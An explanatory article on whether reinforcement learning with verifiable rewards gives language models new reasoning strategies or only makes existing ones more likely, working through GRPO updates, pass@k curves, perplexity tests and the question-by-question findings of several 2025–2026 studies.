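# Does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards discover new strategies or sharpen existing ones?

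## What is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and what is in dispute?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make right attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models whose last stage of training was RLVR. The method has since become standard for mathematics and programming, and developers spend heavily on it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports a budget for post-training (everything after the initial training on text, including RLVR) of more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

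Models trained this way score far higher on mathematics and coding tests than before. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the training teaches a model strategies it did not have. Others think the model had already learned those strategies from text and the training makes it use them more often.

### The starting model and the verifier

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining sets these probabilities by running the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting its parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. A purely pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers often fine-tune it on example conversations and worked solutions. In the RLVR literature, "base model" means the model that reinforcement learning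 starts from, whether purely pretrained or fine-tuned. For example, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used purely pretrained base models for mathematics and fine-tuned ones for code and for questions about images.

A model generates a response by sampling one token after another, and the probability of the response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore also defines a probability distribution over complete responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and a complete response sampled from it during training is called a rollout.

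The verifier is usually a simple program. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family, the mathematics verifier normalizes the final answer, compares it with a reference answer using a symbolic algebra library, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The code verifier runs the response against test cases. Neither checks the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the right number through a faulty argument gets the same reward as one with a sound proof. This also means that the model can be trained without worked solutions.

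### One update on one problem

Most RLVR work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and instead compares the rewards of several rollouts for the same prompt.

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. The answer is 1, because 7 leaves remainder 2 and the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every four steps. The policy produces eight rollouts. Two find the cycle and answer 1, and the other six make various slips and answer something else. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. That gives 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, for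 each correct rollout and −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58, for each wrong one. Other outcomes for a group of eight give other values:

| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

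Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes each token of the two correct rollouts a little more likely in its context, and each token of the six wrong ones a little less likely. If all eight open with the same words, the updates to those words roughly cancel, since the eight advantages sum to zero. The update therefore mainly affects text that differs between correct and wrong rollouts, such as the observation that the powers repeat every four steps. This is a crude way to assign credit, because good and bad steps in the same rollout get the same advantage. If the model finds the cycle but then miscounts, both steps get −0.58, while a useless detour in a correct rollout gets +1.73.

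Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this update equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by a direction that points from the average wrong rollout toward the average correct one. The standard deviation is largest when the group is evenly split between correct and wrong rollouts. When all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation and every advantage are zero and the parameters do not change. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at a group size of eight, 44% of groups would produce no update on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with recorded success rates.

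If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, the first success takes 125,000 groups on average. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that without a single correct sample there is no reward signal, so reinforcement learning cannot improve the policy. This is true for a problem taken in isolation, but a training run covers thousands of problems with one set of parameters, and what the model learns from the solvable ones may raise its success rate on a problem that has never yielded a reward. Much of the disagreement is about how often this happens and how far it extends.

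Two details of the recipe vary. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so they leave the division out. *Olmo 3* and *DeepSeek-V3.2* also leave it out. Without it, the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. The other detail is how GRPO clips its updates, which limits how far a token's probability can usefully move before the policy produces fresh rollouts. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, showed that with the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise nearly to 1. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% to give unlikely tokens more room.

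### The KL penalty, entropy and pass@k

The original form of GRPO contains one more term, the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. Training maximizes expected reward minus beta times this divergence. If the reference model gives a response 1% of the time and the policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. At a beta of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the penalty is less than 0.005, compared with a reward of 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so even this small penalty was for moving away from a recent snapshot, not from the original base model.

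Many recent recipes drop the KL penalty. It came from training on human preferences, where the reward is a learned model that becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule-based verifier does not have this weakness. *DAPO* drops the penalty because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Olmo 3* calls removal common practice, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty available but reports that a weak one, or none, can work better for mathematics. Among later papers, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses no penalty and no reference model. *Frontier Learning* (2026) sets the penalty's weight, beta, to zero except in its longest runs, where a beta of 0.0001 and looser clipping help keep the policy from narrowing too far. The choice matters to the dispute because the best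 possible policy under a fixed penalty is a reweighted copy of the reference model.

The usual measure of that narrowing is entropy, which captures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a set of options, it is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit when each has a 50% probability, and about 0.08 bits when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in its first runs, until the responses in some groups were nearly identical, a problem known as entropy collapse. This also leaves the algorithm little to learn from, since eight copies of one answer all earn the same reward.

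Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independently sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem that a model solves 1% of the time, pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 1%, pass@8 is about 8%, and pass@256 is about 92%. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over all its problems.

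The same training can change accuracy and pass@k by very different amounts. Suppose training raises the success rate on that problem from 1% to 50%. Accuracy rises by 49 points, while pass@256 only goes from 92% to nearly 100%. If training instead raises the success rate on a harder problem from one in 100,000 to 1%, accuracy rises by only about one point, but pass@256 goes from about 0.3% to 92%. The first case looks like a model becoming reliable at something it could already do, and the second looks more like a new ability. This is why much of the evidence takes the form of pass@k curves.

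### Two readings of the same gains

The debate began in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a purely pretrained model, without the usual fine-tuning first. The rewards were for correct final answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start of training. Its responses grew much longer, with more checking of earlier steps and more exploration of alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

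DeepSeek interpreted the result as discovery. It had deliberately left out human-written solutions because it hypothesized that they might limit the model to human ways of reasoning, and it concluded that a model with the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". Games offer a precedent, since programs such as AlphaZero learned to play well through reinforcement learning without human examples. Reinforcement learning also produced a large jump in scores outside DeepSeek. *DAPO* reports raising a smaller purely pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, from near 0% to 50% on the same competition.

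A rise in accuracy, however large, does not decide between the two readings, because both predict it. The rival view, sharpening, is that training shifts probability toward responses the base model already gives at a practical rate. DeepSeek itself had suggested as much a year earlier. In *DeepSeekMath* its researchers applied GRPO to a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and compared it before and after. Training improved the answer that most samples agreed on, but it did not improve pass@k. They inferred that the gain seemed to come from bringing correct responses forward and not from better fundamental capabilities. (The reward in that experiment came from a learned model and not from a verifier, so it is a close relative of RLVR and not quite the thing itself.)

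Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no reinforcement learning, on 500 competition problems. It already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses with such passages were not necessarily more accurate. This is good evidence that the training did not invent the "aha moment", but it is less informative about whether R1-Zero could solve problems that DeepSeek-V3-Base could not. Yue and colleagues studied that larger question using pass@k across many models. Their paper became the main statement of the sharpening position, which holds that RLVR makes correct reasoning paths easier to sample, but that those paths were already in the base model's distribution.

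Later papers have refined the case for discovery. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept that RLVR may add no new knowledge but argue that it can still create a new capability. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about 0.2% of the time. Raising each step to 70% raises that figure to about 17%, so making each step more reliable is enough to bring the problem within practical reach. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a more direct case, reporting that some problems the base model could not solve become solvable during training.

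The question was still open in late 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), from October, describes it as debated. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), from November, takes the sharpening side, at least for arithmetic, arguing that training changes a model's final output distribution but not its internal representations of reasoning errors. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short runs mostly draw out existing ability, while sustained runs can add modest improvements in reasoning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that the answer may depend on how much of the task the base model can already solve.

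If reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards only sharpens existing strategies, developers can forecast much of what further training will produce, including unwanted behavior, by sampling the base model many times. But if it also discovers new strategies, sampling will miss some of those that a longer run produces, and developers will have to base forecasts on what the reward favors and on tests of the model during training.

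## What would count as a new strategy?

Researchers who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether training produced a new strategy or sharpened an existing one, because they have different standards for what counts as a strategy the model already had.

### Strict support and empirical support

By the loosest standard, a strategy is already in the base model if the model could conceivably produce a response that uses it. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are never zero, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite string of tokens. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, notes that this holds in practice. A model's strict support, the set of responses with positive probability,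 therefore contains every possible response. Even a network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives any particular 1,000-token proof a probability of about 10^−5000. By this standard, every strategy is trivially "already in the base model", and no training method could discover a new one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call strict support "too weak for capability analysis" and ask instead what a model can produce on a limited budget.

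Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, turn this idea into a definition. A question is accessible to a model if the model's success rate on one attempt, which is the total probability of all correct responses, is above a small threshold, epsilon. They use the total because even an ordinary response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about 10^−46. In practice they sample n responses and put the question in the model's empirical support if at least one is correct.

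A model that never answers a question correctly in testing may still have a success rate above zero on it. If its success rate is s, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − s)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for s gives the highest success rate compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The success rate could still be as high as 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.037%, or about one in 2,700, after 8,192.

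Studies of RLVR differ greatly in the smallest success rate they can detect. Wang and colleagues sample 128 responses and treat a success rate below 2.3% as incapability. Wu and colleagues sample up to 8,192 responses per mathematics question. A base model with a 1% success rate on a problem would therefore count as incapable under Wang and colleagues' threshold, even though it would solve the problem about 80 times in 8,192 attempts. Chance also affects which questions a model appears able to solve, since a question with a success rate of one in 8,192 yields no success in 8,192 attempts 37% of the time.

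An evaluation can also miss a rare strategy that a training run would find, because training draws many more samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million rollouts, so a strategy that appeared in one of every 3,000 would have turned up almost 1,800 times, often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it. A base model's failure to solve one question in a few thousand attempts is therefore weak evidence that training created a new strategy.

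What a model can reach also depends on the sampling settings. Wu and colleagues use a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The temperature changes these to 97.5% and 2.5%, and top-p sampling then discards the second token, so the model never chooses it. Li and Liu accordingly treat what a model can reach as relative to the base model, the decoding method, the way of scoring answers and the compute budget.

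### Four senses of "new"

The easiest kind of novelty to measure is a problem newly solved within a sampling budget. Wu and colleagues call this expansion, and found that it was rarer than problems that only the base model solved. But a newly solved problem need not involve a new strategy. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, the base model often had the right answer in the wrong format. For example, it put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, or wrote "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the verifier expected only the factors. Reinforcement learning had included these puzzles, and the trained model generally used the expected format. Wu and colleagues corrected for such mismatches before counting, but still list better formatting as one possible source of the remaining gains. Verifier errors can also overstate the base model's ability, because over thousands of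 attempts even a rare wrong acceptance can make it appear to solve a problem.

A strategy can also be new even if the model solves no new problems. Take the earlier problem of finding the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. A base model might multiply by 7 a hundred times, keeping only the remainder at each step, while the trained model looks for the cycle in the remainders. The problem stays in the empirical support because both models solve it, even though they use different strategies.

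Training could also produce a new combination of known steps. Perhaps the base model can replace 7 with 2, its remainder after division by 5, and can find the cycle in the powers of 2, but almost never does one after the other. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the expansion they observed comes from such combinations. Coloring a graph so that no two neighbors match, for instance, takes many local choices, and the base model may often get single choices right but rarely all of them. Some experiments examine this directly by training a model on single steps and testing it on chains of steps.

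A stronger claim is that the model has learned a new elementary step, one that the base model almost never takes even when someone supplies all the steps before it. This is hard to establish, partly because what counts as elementary depends on how finely one divides the solution, and fewer steps will look new when the division is finer. Looking for a cycle, for example, may seem like a single step, but it can be divided into computing a few remainders, writing them in a row and noticing a repeat.

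If each token counts as a step, there is some evidence that training rarely produces new steps. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared the next-token probabilities of base and trained models at each position in the trained models' responses. Where training had changed the probabilities substantially, it had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates. However, a step usually takes many tokens, and a new idea can consist entirely of common words, so training could still produce new steps without new tokens.

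Finally, the model may learn a new rule for when to use which step. A base model might know both repeated multiplication and the search for a cycle, and learn from training to look for a cycle when the exponent is large. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea with hybrid models. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activations that makes the base model take that kind of step. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text, and signals from the trained model determine which adjustment to apply and when.

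For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models on mathematics problems while adjusting only about 5–12% of the tokens. For models trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, they recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps the base model already knows, while imitation adds new steps. The small number of adjustments supports this reading, because so few could not store whole solutions. But the researchers fitted the adjustments to predict the trained model's next tokens, so the adjustments may also carry some information about what to write.

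Timing seems to matter more than the steps in at least one case. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* studied a small model that wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response after training and 0.3 times before. When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule, its accuracy on competition problems fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well.

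### Twenty correct steps in a row

Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the problem once in 10^20 attempts. After training, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, so it solves the problem in about 36% of attempts (0.95^20).

Training could not achieve this on the long problem alone, since even 5.3 million rollouts would almost certainly contain no success. But it could start with shorter problems that use the same steps. On a one-step problem, 57% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success. As the steps become more reliable, the model solves the long problem more often, from about once in a million attempts when each step succeeds 50% of the time to once in 1,250 at 70% and once in 8 at 90%.

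The argument for sharpening is that the base model could already produce every step. Given the first 19 steps, it would get the last one right in one of every ten attempts. If a program checked each step, the model could retry each one until it was right and would finish after about 200 tries in total. The figure of 10^20 comes from making the model start over after every mistake. Training made each step 9.5 times more reliable, which is a large improvement in something the model could do before.

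The argument for discovery is that most problems have no such checker, and without one the base model cannot solve this problem however many attempts it gets. Wang and colleagues take this side because they define capability as solving the whole problem. Also, if a combination of known steps can never count as a new strategy, almost nothing can. For example, every proof consists of familiar inferences, and a chess program that picks legal moves at random can make any move a champion makes.

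Li and Liu's classification takes a middle position by distinguishing behavior in the "tail", which repeated sampling would find, from behavior behind a "barrier", which requires a series of unlikely steps. They use "elicitation" for making tail behavior more common. Crossing a barrier is closer to creation, but they credit it to changes in how the model generates attempts, such as search or feedback on intermediate steps, and not to the reward alone. In the 20-step case, the short problems arguably make the crossing possible, because each step can be rewarded before the model has ever completed the full chain.

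The per-step figure of 10% also doesn't show what the base model does the other 90% of the time. If it makes many different mistakes, each rarer than the correct step, always choosing its most likely step would solve the problem without training. In that case, training has only removed noise. But if one mistake has a probability of 60%, choosing the most likely step fails every time, and training has to make the correct step more likely than the mistake. It is more natural to say that this model has learned which step to take.

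*What RL Brings to Reasoning* has evidence on this from 120 AIME problems. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the responses, but inserted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy reached 18.4%. These responses all began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, which alone raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%. Using the base model's own first choice where the models disagreed removed noise and added 1.5 points. Switching to the trained model's choice added another 3.7. So after the opening, changed preferences explain more of the gain than removing noise does.

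In the 20-step case, then, the trained model has newly solved a problem with a new combination of steps, but it has no new elementary step. Its rule for choosing steps is new if training reversed its preferences, but not if training only removed noise. A new rule can make a large difference. If training taught the model to recognize each mistake and try again, the model could solve the problem in one long response with about 200 attempted steps, even if its chance of getting each step right stayed at 10%.

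To forecast what training will produce, it makes sense to test individual steps as well as whole problems. Sampling complete solutions from the base model would never have shown that it could learn to solve this problem, but testing the steps separately would have shown that it could already do each one. Those tests would not have shown whether training would make the steps reliable enough to solve the whole problem.

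### Perplexity as a test of novelty

Another approach is to calculate how likely the base model was to write a response that the trained model produced. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Perplexity is 1 if the base model gave every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gave every token a probability of one half. Yue and colleagues use low perplexity under the base model as part of their case that RLVR adds no new reasoning.

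The weakness of this test is that it uses an average. The table shows four hypothetical 2,000-token responses. The base model assigns a probability of 0.9 to every token the table doesn't mention.

| Response | Perplexity | Chance that the base model takes all the decisive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1.11 | – |
| One decisive token with a probability of one in a million | 1.12 | 1 in 10^6 |
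| 20 decisive tokens with a probability of 10% each | 1.14 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 200 unusual word choices with a probability of 1% each, no unusual step | 1.74 | – |

The two responses that the base model would practically never produce look almost the same as the ordinary one. The response that stands out only has unusual wording. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result, that a model can make a confident mistake on an input while its log-perplexity on that input is arbitrarily close to zero.

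Wu and colleagues measured a base model's perplexity on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from OlympiadBench, a set of competition questions. Perplexity is higher when text is less probable under the model. It was 1.17 on questions that only the base model solved, 1.41 on those that only the trained model solved, and 1.62 on those that neither solved. The base model thus tends to be less familiar with the reasoning in solutions to problems it cannot solve. But an average of 1.41 could reflect one missing idea, a long series of slightly unlikely steps or a different writing style.

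Looking at tokens one by one is more informative than averaging over them, because an average can easily hide the few changes that matter. *Sparse but Critical* found almost no change in the probabilities at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with *DAPO*'s method, and at more than 98% for one trained with a more conservative recipe. The *DAPO* model also sometimes overrode the base model's confident predictions, and a new step would be most likely to appear at those positions.

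But a token can be unlikely without being important. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the tokens taken from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording. To find the decisive ones, researchers have to change tokens and see what happens to the answer. *Sparse but Critical* did this in bulk and found that putting a small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

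## Does the base model already solve, with enough attempts, what the trained model solves?

Given a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, the base model solves nearly all the tested benchmark problems that the trained model solves, and usually some that the trained model no longer solves. The trained model solves a small number that the base model doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether the base model's rare successes are genuine and whether comparing the total number of problems solved obscures real gains from training.

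*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 grade-school word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Of 64 answers sampled from the base model for each problem, 23.5% were correct on average, and all 29 problems had at least one correct answer.

### The crossing curves

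In April 2025, Yue and colleagues ran this kind of test across many models. For mathematics, they compared purely pretrained models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that another project, SimpleRL-Zoo, had trained with GRPO. That training rewarded only correct answers. They also included two trained models with unusually high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024.

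The base models got no worked examples in their prompts. All models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and most could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers drew 128 responses per problem on most of the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the small ones, including AIME. If c of n responses are correct, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct response. For example, with two correct responses out of 128, pass@64 is about 75%. When k equals n, the estimate is 1 for any problem with at least one correct response and 0 otherwise, so the right-hand end of each curve is the share of problems the model solved at least once.

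On every mathematics benchmark, the trained model led with one attempt (k = 1), but the base model overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level questions in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128, or about 24 questions. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B started up to 30 points ahead of their base models but ended up behind. The code and image benchmarks, where the starting models were fine-tuned, showed the same pattern.

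Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves to see how the curves change over a run. They applied GRPO to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and held back 821 similar ones. All figures are percentages:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
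| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but accuracy on held-out problems rose only about 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. At 128 problems per step, the full run went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore seems to come from continuing to train on problems the model had already seen.

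The choice of algorithm mattered little. Across six algorithms, held-out pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped a little, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a KL penalty (beta = 0.001) left accuracy about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the base model.

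To measure how much room for improvement training leaves, Yue and colleagues subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The gap on held-out problems was 41 to 45 points for all six algorithms. They treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound, so a perfect sharpening method would solve on the first attempt everything the base model solves in 256 attempts. By that standard, current methods achieve less than half of what sharpening could. But pass@256 is an upper bound only if training cannot discover new strategies, which is the point in dispute. Some of the base model's successes may also be lucky guesses, which would make the real gap smaller.

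The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion as the curves. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others. On about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

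The perplexity test is weaker evidence. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. The researchers took this as evidence for sharpening, but two problems are a very small sample. Perplexity is also averaged over a whole response, which can hide unlikely steps within it.

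The paper attributes the results to the number of possible text sequences, which is far too large to explore at random. Training on a game can start from an untrained model and still find rewards by chance, but a language model needs pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding. Its rollouts then stay close to what pretraining made likely, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in them. The paper limits this conclusion to current methods and leaves open whether much larger runs, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, would give a different result.

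### Gains and losses, question by question

A pass@k curve averages over questions, so a newly solved question can cancel out one the model no longer solves. Wu and colleagues avoided this by recording, for each question, whether only the base model, only the trained model, both or neither solved it. Most of their starting models had already learned long reasoning by imitating a stronger model, so they were not purely pretrained. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 per question in other subjects, except for OLMo-2, which got 256.

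| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the base model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

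Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL, which was trained for an unusually long time on many kinds of tasks, lost 175 and gained 48, 39 of them outside mathematics. The gained questions make up about 2% of all the questions it solved.

Some of these changes are due to chance. If training had changed nothing, a question that only one of the two models solved would be equally likely to fall in either column. ProRL's split of 48 to 175 is far too uneven to be chance, and so is Skywork's 26 to 86. But 16 to 23 and 83 to 104 could easily be chance, so the results for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 are not good evidence of a net loss. Some of the gains are also due to chance, because even a model that had learned nothing would solve some questions that its base model had narrowly missed.

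Wu and colleagues also plotted curves for individual types of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, which the table leaves out. In a hard version of the graph-coloring task, the trained model solved 96% of puzzles on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. In a leg-counting task, the trained model had become so consistent that it improved only from 28% on one attempt to 30% on 1,024, while the base model rose from 4% to 40%.

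The trained model did better on a few tasks. On boxnet, a planning puzzle, it scored 49% after 16,384 attempts, compared with 35% for the base model, and its score at 1,024 attempts was already higher than the base model's at 16,384. On graph coloring with 20 vertices, the trained model succeeded on 88% of first attempts and the base model on none, but by 4,096 attempts the base model had solved 90% of the puzzles and was still improving. The trained model's advantage on graph coloring therefore looks mostly like a large gain in reliability, though it would have looked like a new ability if the test had stopped at eight attempts.

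Coverage can also rise and then fall during one run. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training with *DAPO*'s method. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some intermediate checkpoints had gained more questions than they had lost, but the final one had a net loss on both. On OlympiadBench, gains fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61. Comparing only the final model with the base model would miss the earlier gains.

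### Lucky guesses

One objection is that the base model's rare successes may not be real solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time, and a model that narrowed the range a little would do better.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of Qwen2.5-32B reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning. One AIME problem is about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model's solution treated the rhombus as a square, misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, and still reached the correct answer, 480. Ordinary pass@k counts this solution as a success.

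They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, the same model after RLVR. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the solutions. On two easier benchmarks the difference was small because the base model also soon found correct solutions, and on Minerva training brought no improvement.

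Another language model, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, graded the reasoning in each response three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for responses that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Repeated grading helps with random errors, but the grader may make the same mistake all three times. Its instructions also listed missing steps as an error, which could count against the base model's shorter answers. On five mathematics benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found that the base model's responses averaged about 1,400 tokens and DAPO-32B's about 5,000.

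Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. On GSM8K, they looked at the problems that each model solved at least once but in less than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and produced a sound solution to 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that the base model occasionally got right when it had to answer without any reasoning. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six, not counting one unclear case, and the trained model to four out of six.

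These checks show that many of the rare successes are real, but the AIME numbers are tiny and come from a 7-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues studied a larger model with a different training recipe, so both findings can be true.

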